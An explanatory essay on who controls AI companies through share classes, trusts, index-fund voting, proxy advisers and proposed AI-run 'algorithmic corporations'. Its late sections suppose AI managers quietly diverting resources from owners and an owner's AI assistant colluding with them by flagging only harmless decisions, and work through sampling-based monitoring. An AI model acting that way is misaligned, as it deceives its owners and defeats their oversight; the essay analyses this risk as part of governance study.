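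In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how shareholders had lost control of America's largest companies. AT&T had hundreds of thousands of shareholders, and the largest owned less than 1 per cent of the stock. Berle and Means classified 44 per cent of the 200 biggest non-financial companies as under "management control". In these companies, no shareholder owned enough to challenge the managers, who in practice picked the directors and then collected the votes of scattered shareholders to confirm them.

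They also described people who kept control through a legal device, such as non-voting shares. In 1925 the investment bank Dillon, Read sold non-voting shares in the carmaker Dodge Brothers to the public. It kept control of the $130 million company with voting shares that had cost it less than $2.25 million. After a public outcry, the New York Stock Exchange stopped listing non-voting common shares and largely kept to that policy until the 1980s.

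Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the cost of separating ownership from control in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). If a founder who owns a whole company spends $100 million of its money on a project that he enjoys but that earns nothing, he loses $100 million. If he had sold 86 per cent of the shares and kept control, he would lose only $14 million and the other owners would lose $86 million. He would go ahead with the project if he valued it at more than $14 million.

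Jensen and Meckling expected investors to anticipate this and pay less for the shares, so the founder would bear the cost when he sold them. Their model assumes that outside shares carry no votes. A fair discount may satisfy an investor, but it doesn't give citizens who want the company to behave differently any say in what it does.

### Why small owners ignore votes

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has 10 billion shares with one vote each. Its shareholders must choose between two boards, and the better one would make the company 1 per cent more valuable. If that board won, a citizen with $1,000 of stock would gain $10, and a fund that owned 5 per cent would gain $500 million.

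An owner who cares only about money has a reason to study the choice if

p × b × W > c

where p is the chance that the owner's votes decide the result, b is the proportion by which the right choice raises the company's value, W is the value of the owner's shares, and c is the cost of finding out which choice is right.

Suppose the result without a given owner's votes is equally likely to fall anywhere between a defeat by 2 billion votes and a victory by 2 billion. The citizen's ten votes have a 1 in 400 million chance of deciding it, so they are worth a few millionths of a cent, while two hours of reading at $25 an hour cost $50. The fund's 500 million votes have a one in eight chance and are worth $62.5 million, so the fund can easily afford $500,000 for analysts.

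Citizens who care about other people have a much better reason to read before voting. If the better board would also spare 200 million people a loss of $600 each, another $120 billion is at stake, and a 1 in 400 million chance of securing it is worth $300. Small owners can also share the cost of research, as investors do when they use index funds or pay for advice on how to vote.

If one person has a majority of the votes, p is zero for everyone else. A fund with $50 billion of stock then has no more chance of changing the result than a citizen with $1,000.

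### Alphabet and Meta

When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each and sold shares with one. In 2014 the company gave its shareholders a new class of share with no votes, which allowed the founders to sell stock without losing control. At the end of 2024 they had about 52 per cent of the votes, according to the annual report of Google's parent, Alphabet, and owned roughly 12 per cent of the company across all three classes. If Page and Brin vote together, they can elect and remove every director.

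At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg has nearly all the ten-vote shares. If someone owns a fraction f of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, that person's fraction of the votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

Zuckerberg owned about 13.6 per cent of Meta in 2025 but held about 61 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one. He therefore chooses the whole board. He would keep his majority until his stake fell below about 9.1 per cent. Meta could increase its number of shares by almost half, and sell all the new ones to the public, before that happened.

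Meta's outside shareholders have been outvoted even when most of them agreed. In 2019, about 83 per cent of their votes were in favour of a proposal to give every share one vote, but those votes in favour made up only about a quarter of all votes cast.

In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report each year on the risks of misinformation from generative AI and on how well it was dealing with them. The proposal received about 17 per cent of the votes cast. Zuckerberg cast roughly two-thirds of the votes, because he always votes his shares and many small owners don't vote theirs. A little over half of the other votes were therefore in favour. American companies can usually ignore shareholder proposals even when they pass. They have to accept the results of director elections, but at Meta Zuckerberg's votes decide those too.

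Shareholders have sometimes had more success in court. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify.

### SpaceX

In 2026, Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which went public in June. SpaceX's public shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board on their own, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before the listing. Musk can also choose the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all the votes.

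Before SpaceX's listing, Elon Musk had about 85 per cent of the votes and 94 per cent of the Class B shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. These figures imply that he owned about 46 per cent of the company, or more if he also had ordinary shares. For every 100 Class B shares, Musk had 94, which gave him 940 votes at ten votes each. If those were 85 per cent of all votes, there were about 1,106 votes in total. Class B shares carried 1,000 of them, so there were about 106 ordinary shares with one vote each, and Musk owned 94 of about 206 shares.

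SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. On these figures, the new investors bought about 4 per cent of the company but less than 1 per cent of the votes.

SpaceX shareholders also have less access to the courts than most shareholders. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law allows it to block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3 per cent of its stock. A 3 per cent stake would be worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Other disputes must go to private arbitration, and investors can't join in a class action. At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and persuaded a court to cancel it, although Musk won it back on appeal in 2025.

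These protections are important in deals like the merger with xAI, where Musk controlled both companies and so was on both sides of the sale. SpaceX earned a profit of $791 million in 2024, but the combined company lost $4.94 billion in 2025, largely because of spending on AI, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The price may have been fair, and the merger may turn out well for SpaceX's investors. But if Musk sells the company another of his businesses, small shareholders will have very little power to object.

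### OpenAI

At OpenAI, control doesn't depend on the number of shares. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft had about 27 per cent of the company, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but couldn't appoint anyone to the board. The foundation appoints every director and can remove them at any time. Later fundraising has probably reduced both stakes.

The foundation's directors, not the public, choose their successors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the conditions they set, but citizens can influence those officials only through state elections.

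Legal control may also give less power in a crisis. The nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, but it still gave way to OpenAI's staff and investors.

Investors might have more influence over OpenAI before it lists than afterwards. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027.

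### Anthropic

Anthropic separated voting power from ownership more thoroughly than the others. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes five share classes, and only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who has it | Part in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, employees and investors, including the public | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
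| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic wants them to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust has the final say over who fills most board seats, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace enough directors to form a majority willing to dismiss him.

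The founders' single Class F share decides the other board seats and almost everything else that shareholders vote on. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven had about 1.7 billion Class A shares before the listing, including some they hadn't yet received. After the listing there were about 13.2 billion shares, or about 18 billion counting employees' options and shares reserved for future awards, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The founders sold a small number of shares in the listing and now own between 9 and 13 per cent of the company. Four founders who together own between 5 and 7 per cent can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on these matters.

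The founders' Class A shares also carry votes, which could bring their total close to 60 per cent if all seven vote the same way. New shares can't dilute the 50.1 per cent. Zuckerberg would lose control if Meta issued enough stock, but Anthropic's founders could sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares and still win every general vote.

Public investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the listing, according to Anthropic (2026), or a little over 8 per cent of the company. They got roughly 6 per cent of the general votes, assuming Amazon and Google's parent, which together own close to 30 per cent, have only non-voting shares. This isn't enough to elect anyone. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so for now owners of Class A shares can make money only by selling them.

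Google's leverage over Anthropic comes from its chips and data centres, which Anthropic can't easily replace, rather than from its shares. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic before the listing, under a contract that limits it to 15 per cent, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026). Those shares carry no general votes. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing. Citizens with the same number of shares wouldn't have this leverage.

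The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This power might stop a trust that had strayed from its purpose, but it also lets insiders overrule the body meant to supervise them.

The founders' control will end once most of them have left. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust will still choose the majority, but other shareholders could elect some of the remaining directors. thezvi expects the founders to lose control well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, citizens' votes would begin to matter only after they had lost most of their other leverage.

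Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profits against its purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by the company. Public shareholders do have one useful right, which is to sue to enforce that duty. Under Delaware law, people can do this if they together own $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind. Two thousand citizens with $1,000 each would be enough, but someone harmed by the company who owned no shares couldn't sue on this ground. But the court would accept any informed decision by disinterested directors that a sensible person could have made, so the citizens would probably lose unless the directors had behaved very badly.

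### Is concentrated control a good thing?

Founders usually say that they need control to think long term. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of losses. Directors who feared losing their seats over the next year's profits might have closed it. The New York Times Company similarly defends giving special shares to the family that has run it for over a century. Most people wouldn't want investors to be able to sack an editor whose reporting had upset advertisers. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the newspaper among the models for Anthropic's structure.

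The evidence on how dual-class shares affect company value is mixed. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that American dual-class companies tended to be worth less when insiders held more of the votes, and worth more when insiders owned more of the company. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2018) found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose the advantage as they age. This suggests that founder control is often useful at first and should expire. But both studies measured value to investors, and a company can raise its market value in ways that are bad for everyone else.

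The mission argument is stronger for AI than for most industries. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, delaying it might cost shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, while most of the people the delay protected would own no shares. Anthropic warns investors that it might make decisions that hurt its profits. A trust with no financial stake can accept such a loss more easily than a fund that has promised its clients high returns.

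Jensen and Meckling wanted the people in control of a company to own a large part of it, so that they would care about its profits. A safety trust needs people in control who own little of the company, so that profits don't sway their decisions. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth should weaken their financial motive to take risks. But it will also leave them with even less to lose if they run the company badly, and nobody outside the company can vote them out.

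The people in charge may not use their freedom for safety. thezvi thinks that Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that Anthropic won't slow the development of advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too. The trustees don't answer to the public. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, existing trustees elect new ones.

Founders can also use their control to ignore good advice. For years, some Meta shareholders tried to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Zuckerberg still owned 13.6 per cent, he would bear about $2.4 billion of the maximum cost and the other shareholders about $15.6 billion.

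SpaceX's shareholders can't throw Musk out, though he told Tesla's investors in 2025 that he didn't want that much control over their company. He said he wanted enough influence to keep it on a good course, but not so much that they couldn't throw him out if he went crazy.

Shareholders without enough votes to control a company can still put pressure on it by selling their shares. In October 2022, after Meta had lost more than half its market value in a year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging the company to cut staff and spending. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs two weeks later. The letter may not have caused them, but a falling share price can hurt even a founder who can't lose a vote, because it makes the founder poorer and makes it harder to recruit staff with stock. This pressure nearly always favours higher profits, however. It would be much less useful to citizens who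 wanted a company to give up a profitable product, since investors would tend to sell if it agreed.

### What a larger public stake would change

Suppose a public fund bought 10 per cent of each company from its present outside investors, and the voting rules stayed the same.

| Company | Who chooses most directors | Their part of the company | Their votes | The public fund's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
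| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Roughly 12 per cent | About 52 per cent | About 8 per cent, or none if it bought non-voting shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 14 per cent | About 61 per cent | About 4.5 per cent |
| SpaceX | Musk | At least about 45 per cent | About 85 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | About 26 per cent in October 2025 | Special right to appoint the whole board | None on the choice of directors |
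| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Special right to elect most directors; the founders have at least 50.1 per cent of general votes | About 7 per cent |

The fund would be most likely to have influence at Alphabet. Page and Brin have only a narrow majority together, and neither has one alone. If they disagreed, or if either sold or gave away enough ten-vote shares, outside shareholders could decide elections, and 8 per cent of the votes might be enough to change the result.

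At Meta, the fund would receive a tenth of every dividend and could publicly embarrass the board, but it couldn't elect a director without Zuckerberg's agreement. Even if it bought every share he didn't own, he would still have 61 per cent of the votes. The fund would have even less power at SpaceX, although a 10 per cent stake would clear the 3 per cent threshold for lawsuits. The ability to sue might matter more than its votes, because Musk can outvote the fund, whereas a judge would decide a lawsuit.

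The fund would have no say over who ran OpenAI. At Anthropic it could sue and vote, but it couldn't fill any board seats until the founders' special share expired. According to thezvi, the 5 per cent that Anthropic has promised to its own Public Benefit Fund will also be in non-voting shares. These would normally become voting shares if that fund gave them to citizens, who would then have about 3.5 per cent of the general votes.

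A buyer has the best chance of changing these rules before paying, while the company still wants the money. But investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, so it could easily have turned away anyone who insisted on more votes.

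## Votes cast on the owners' behalf, by fund managers and by AI systems

Some important AI companies have no founder with special votes. Microsoft, which runs data centres for AI and owns part of OpenAI, gives every share one vote and has no controlling shareholder, and the same is true of the chipmaker Nvidia. Outside shareholders could replace the board at either company. But someone else casts the votes for most people with a stake in these companies, because they hold it through a pension or an index fund, which buys all the shares in a list such as the S&P 500 (about 500 of the largest American companies).

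### One nurse's share of Microsoft

Suppose a nurse has $50,000 in her employer's retirement plan, all in an S&P 500 index fund, and Microsoft makes up 5 per cent of the fund. She has $2,500 invested in Microsoft, but she holds it through several organizations and does not vote at its annual meeting herself.

| Who | What they have | Their part in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | An account in the plan | Usually none |
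| Her employer's plan | Shares in the index fund | Chooses which funds to offer, and can vote on the fund's own affairs |
| The index fund | Shares in Microsoft | Has the right to vote, but leaves the decision to its manager |
| The fund manager | A yearly fee | Decides how to vote |
| A proxy adviser | A fee from the manager | Recommends how to vote, and may submit the votes |
| A custodian bank and a central depository | The shares, for safekeeping | Pass the votes on to Microsoft |

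According to Haynes Boone's *DOL Guidance Clarifies Proxy Advisors May Be Fiduciaries* (2026), American pension law treats the voting rights on a plan's shares as the plan's property, so whoever casts the votes must act for the plan's members. The managers of ordinary funds must also vote in their clients' best interest. In practice, both duties are to serve financial interests, as is the duty of an employee stock plan's trustee, so a manager couldn't safely vote against a profitable AI product just because it threatened nurses' jobs.

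Members of a traditional state pension plan have even less say in the vote. Their pensions usually depend on their salary and years of service, so they have no shares of their own, and the plan's board or its managers vote. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the largest public plans stand to gain from Anthropic. Those gains would make the promised pensions safer but wouldn't normally make them larger.

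### The three largest index managers

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street run most of the money in American index funds. *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, 2022) estimated that at the end of 2021 the three together held about 22 per cent of a typical S&P 500 company. They cast about 25 per cent of the votes, because many other shareholders don't vote. Their share may be larger now, since index funds have kept growing.

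If the three managers vote the same way, their opponents need two-thirds of the remaining votes to win. The managers would therefore have a great deal of leverage over a company like Microsoft if they wanted to use it.

Fund managers rarely vote against company management. BlackRock voted as management recommended on about 88 per cent of some 154,000 proposals in the year to June 2026, according to its *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). It supported about 9 per cent of the 982 shareholder proposals. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026).

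These figures don't prove that the managers neglect their clients. Most proposals are routine, and some shareholder proposals are badly written or would be bad for the company. BlackRock also opposed directors at 1,819 companies because it thought the board wasn't independent enough. But it has only a little over 60 people to do this work, or about one for every 2,500 proposals.

Bebchuk and Hirst explained in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) why managers might spend so little. In the earlier example, a fund with a one in eight chance of deciding an election would gain by spending $500,000 on analysts, because the better board would bring it $500 million. But that gain belongs to the fund's investors. A manager charging 0.05 per cent a year would earn only $250,000 more a year, and a one in eight chance of that is worth $31,250. The manager would need 16 years of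 higher fees to recover the cost of the analysts.

Managers may also lose money by challenging a company. The company might be a client that pays them to run its employees' retirement plan, or it might complain to politicians that index managers are too powerful. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three managers spent less than 0.2 per cent of their fee income on overseeing companies.

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock (2020) replied in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* that the big managers still have stronger incentives than almost any other shareholder. They own so much that even a tiny fee on the gains is worth something, and what they learn about one board election helps them with the next. Some evidence suggests that they make a difference. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim (2016) found in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* that companies with more index-fund ownership had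 more independent directors and more equal voting rights.

Index managers have also helped to unseat directors when someone else ran the campaign. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board because the big index managers supported some of the firm's candidates. But Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for shareholders, and it would probably have lost if it had asked them to give up profits for the public's sake.

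The rules make it risky for the managers to start such a fight themselves. An investor with more than 5 per cent of an American company must file detailed reports if it tries to influence who controls the company, but can otherwise use a much shorter form. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, said that an investor could lose the right to use the short form if it made its support for directors depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say. This is a serious obstacle to leverage, which depends on such threats.

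### Letting savers choose

BlackRock began to let some clients decide how to vote their part of a fund's shares in 2022, and Vanguard did the same in 2023. This is called pass-through voting. In Vanguard's programme, a saver picks one of five voting policies. If savers who own 4 per cent of a fund pick the same policy, the fund follows that policy when voting 4 per cent of its Microsoft shares.

About 507,000 investors took part in Vanguard's voting programme in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier (Vanguard 2026). But Vanguard also expanded eligibility from about 4 million people in 2025 (Vanguard 2025) to nearly 22 million now (Vanguard, *Investor Choice*), so the share taking part rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 per cent. The 2026 participants owned $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible funds, or 3.8 per cent.

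| Policy | How the shares vote | Portion of participating money, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's directors recommend | 38 per cent |
| Vanguard's fund policy | As they would have if the saver hadn't chosen | 28 per cent |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | With a focus on shareholders' wealth | 22 per cent |
| Glass Lewis ESG | With more weight on environmental and social concerns | 12 per cent |
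| Mirror | In the same proportions as other shareholders' votes | 1 per cent |

Of every $1,000 eligible for pass-through voting, about $14 went to the policy that always votes with the directors and less than $5 to the one most concerned with the environment and society. So far, pass-through voting has probably given company boards more votes than it has taken from them.

These percentages are weighted by dollars, so they mostly reflect the choices of wealthy investors. In 2025, among customers with accounts at Vanguard itself, those with less than $100,000 assigned 40 per cent of their participating money to the ESG voting policy and 8 per cent to the wealth-focused one. Those with more than $5 million assigned 13 per cent to the ESG policy and 30 per cent to the wealth-focused one. If every citizen owned an equal stake in AI companies, the votes might look more like those of the small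 accounts. This is weak evidence, though, because people who pick a policy may differ from those who don't.

In a Vanguard survey, 57 per cent of investors said they were interested in programmes of this kind, far more than have used one. Savers may not think it worth the trouble, since each has almost no effect on the result. Sometimes employers choose for them. Nearly 80 have picked a voting policy for their retirement plans, which have more than a million members, so the nurse's employer might choose for her.

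BlackRock's programme is much larger. According to BlackRock, clients with $923 billion were using it in June 2026, or 23 per cent of the $3.96 trillion eligible. It began with institutions such as pension funds, which probably still account for most of the money. The policy an institution chooses may not be the one its members want. When BlackRock tried the scheme with individual investors in 2024, it continued to vote on behalf of those it said had chosen not to participate.

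Large clients with their own accounts at BlackRock can decide how to vote on a particular issue at a particular company. Others choose from a list of 16 voting policies, including ones for Catholics, climate-conscious investors and union pension funds. None is specifically about AI. A saver can't use a general policy to vote against one Microsoft director who has neglected AI safety while supporting most of the others.

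### Proxy advisers, and the AI tools that replace them

An index manager that votes on tens of thousands of proposals can't study them all closely, so many investors buy research from a proxy adviser. Two companies, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the market, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). They recommend how to vote and often submit the votes too.

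Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, thinks proxy advisers have too much power. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), he said that they can influence companies without buying any shares, and admitted that the SEC's own past actions may have encouraged investors to rely on them. Many investors' votes follow the adviser's recommendation by default, and Daly pointed out how much effort it takes to override a default (*SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

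In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to examine proxy advisers, including whether they put political aims ahead of investors' returns. In April 2026 the Labor Department said that an adviser to pension plans may owe plan members the same legal duties as the people who run the plans. In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it said it had no current intention of challenging ISS under antitrust law.

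Texas, Kansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Oklahoma passed laws that require proxy advisers to make extra disclosures when they recommend voting against management, but not when they recommend voting with it. This makes it more expensive for advisers to criticize a company than to support it. Courts have temporarily blocked all of these laws but Kentucky's, largely on free speech grounds, though the advisers haven't yet won final rulings.

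Some asset managers are dropping proxy advisers. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using them for votes at American companies, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to Banking Dive. Portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. Wells Fargo also decided to rely more on its own analysis, according to Mondaq's *SEC And Large Banks Continue Pushback On Proxy Advisers After JPMorgan*.

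The proxy adviser Glass Lewis plans to replace its single standard policy in September 2027 with four, ranging in focus from financial performance to sustainability. Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026) reports that the change is partly because AI makes it easier to tailor policies to each client.

Replacing shared proxy advisers with private AI tools might make voting better informed, but it might also make it harder for shareholders to act together. When ISS and Glass Lewis both opposed a director, hundreds of investors received the same advice at the same time. If each investor has its own tool, some may oppose the director while others may not notice the problem. But if most of the tools run on the same few AI models, they might all make the same mistake. There is also a new conflict of interest, because a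 fund manager might use a tool that runs on Google's Gemini to help decide whether to re-elect the directors of Google's parent, Alphabet.

AI could in principle make pass-through voting much more precise. Daly suggested that AI tools could produce recommendations that match clients' preferences, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*. He also said that AI systems that can cast votes themselves shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). In the nurse's case, the manager's tool would follow her wishes only if the manager asked her what they were.

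Daly has also suggested that index funds needn't vote at all in many situations. SEC staff were still working on the policy when he later returned to the subject, according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*. Not voting would save money, but it would give more power to the shareholders who still vote. Suppose a founder owns 30 of a company's 100 shares, index managers own 22, and other investors vote 28 and leave 20 unvoted. The founder has 30 of the 80 votes cast, or 37.5 per cent. If the index managers stop voting, the founder has 30 of 58, or about 52 per cent, which is enough to control the company without buying more shares.

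### When AI systems run the company

Fund managers and proxy advisers decide how to vote on what a company's managers do. If AI systems become the company's managers, owners may also find it much harder to know what they are voting on.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form for such companies called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, without which nobody could legally sign a contract or spend money for the A-corp. The manager could then give other AI systems limited permissions. Existing law would have to change. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human.

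The proposal is mainly about liability. If an AI system causes harm, the certificate shows which A-corp is responsible and who owns it. The AI managers would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and lawsuits, even if they didn't care about the law.

By the same argument, though, owners could lose out. *How to Count AIs* expects an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, who would want to hold on to its resources. A manager that pays a large dividend has less to spend on computing power than one that keeps the profits. Since A-corps that run out of resources would fail, competition could favour managers that pay their owners as little as they can get away with. The owners would still legally own the company, and a court might agree that the money was theirs, but they would first have to notice that it was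 being withheld.

Owners could find it difficult to notice when AI managers act against their interests. Suppose an A-corp's AI systems make a million decisions a day, and 50 of them quietly benefit the AI managers at the owners' expense. If the owners employ people to read 200 randomly chosen decisions a day, these readers will see a bad one every 100 working days on average. If the decisions are so complicated that the readers recognize only one in 20 of the bad ones they see, catching the first will take an average of 2,000 working days, or about eight years.

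Shareholders have never been able to follow everything that human managers do, but those managers can go to prison, and they need employees, who sometimes refuse orders or talk to a journalist. OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman because the company needed them. A company without staff has nobody to resign in protest or leak a document, so its owners would depend more on reading the records themselves.

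### AI assistants for shareholders

Owners could use their own AI systems to check what the managers do. Suppose an assistant reads all one million daily decisions and flags half of the 50 bad ones, along with one in 1,000 of the harmless ones by mistake. The readers can still examine only 200 of the roughly 1,025 decisions flagged each day. About five of those 200 would be bad, and if the readers again recognize one bad decision in 20, they would catch one about every four working days instead of one every eight years.

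If the assistant secretly follows the AI managers' instructions and flags only harmless decisions, the readers would examine 200 false alarms a day and never catch anything. They would do better choosing decisions at random. Owners who use an assistant should therefore keep checking some decisions that it didn't flag.

AI assistants could also help small shareholders vote. Few of these shareholders have a financial reason to study the voting documents, but an assistant could read them for a few cents and vote according to its user's stated views on, say, job losses or dangerous models. If ten million people did this, a company could no longer count on small owners to ignore its elections. The nurse could do the same only if her fund accepted detailed instructions from her, which funds currently have no duty to do.

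If the nurse's fund manager supplies the assistant, the manager can tell it to consider only her financial interest. If Microsoft supplies it, she might reasonably question its advice on Microsoft's directors. Even an assistant she pays for herself runs on a model that some company trained, and *How to Count AIs* points out that no human fully controls or observes all the influences that shape an AI system's goals. One user would find it almost impossible to detect a slight bias towards management, but that bias could change the result of an election if millions of shareholders used the same assistant.

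The nurse could ask assistants from rival companies and compare their answers. Google has little reason to protect Microsoft's directors, so this should work fairly well for votes on who sits on Microsoft's board. It would work less well for a proposal to slow the development of advanced AI, which could cost all of the companies money.

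## Public wealth funds: who votes the shares and who can capture the fund

A saver who dislikes how Vanguard votes can often move her money to another manager, but a public wealth fund holds assets for a whole population, and citizens can't leave it. Its managers therefore don't have to worry about losing customers. A government may also want to use the fund's votes for its own purposes. For both reasons, the rules about who runs the fund matter even more than at an ordinary fund manager.

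### Seven choices

| Choice | A protective rule | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the managers | Someone other than a minister appoints them for a fixed term | A minister who threatens their jobs |
| Who votes the shares | The managers, or a body of citizens, vote without taking instructions | A government that uses the companies for its own ends |
| What the mandate says | A goal that outsiders can measure, such as a rate of return | Managers who can justify any purchase or vote |
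| How much the government may withdraw | A yearly limit, such as the fund's expected return | A government that spends the capital before an election |
| Whether citizens hold individual accounts | Each person owns a slice in their own name | A government that quietly takes the money |
| What the fund publishes | Holdings, votes, reasons and audited accounts | Theft and secret favours |
| How hard the rules are to change | Changes need a large majority or two successive parliaments | A government that abolishes the other protections |

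Some of these protections interfere with one another. If no minister can dismiss the managers, citizens will also find it hard to remove them. Individual accounts make it obvious when a government takes money, but their owners will press for the right to cash them in.

The United States has made few of these choices. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 Trump administration investments in companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. Separate agencies made the deals, and the income goes back to the government with no fixed purpose. Senator Sanders's bill would instead put a commission in charge of one fund.

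### Norway's fund

Norway has been saving its government's oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global since the 1990s. The fund is worth about $2.2 trillion, according to The News International's *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026), or nearly $400,000 for each Norwegian. It owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies.

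The Norwegian people own the country's wealth fund, and their government and parliament act for them. The finance ministry has overall responsibility, but important decisions about risk need parliament's support, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model*. The ministry writes the mandate, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money. The bank's executive board, whose members the government appoints, chooses the fund's chief executive. A minister who wanted the fund to vote its shares a particular way would therefore have to put pressure on the central bank.

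The fund's mandate is to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. The ministry chooses an index for the fund to follow, and that index explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in the fund's returns. This leaves the managers little room to reward friends. Governments are supposed to spend only the expected return after inflation, about 3 per cent of the fund a year on average.

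Norwegians don't have individual accounts in the fund, and parliament can change its rules with only an ordinary majority, as it did in November 2025 when it suspended the fund's ethical exclusions. The fund has avoided trouble mainly because Norway's large parties have agreed for decades on how to run it. A country without that agreement could copy the rules and get a much worse result.

### How Norway votes

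In 2025 Norway's wealth fund voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 shareholder meetings and followed the board's recommendation on 94 per cent of them, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. BlackRock's figure was 88 per cent, though the two don't own the same companies. Public ownership evidently hasn't made the Norwegian fund's managers more likely than private ones to vote against boards.

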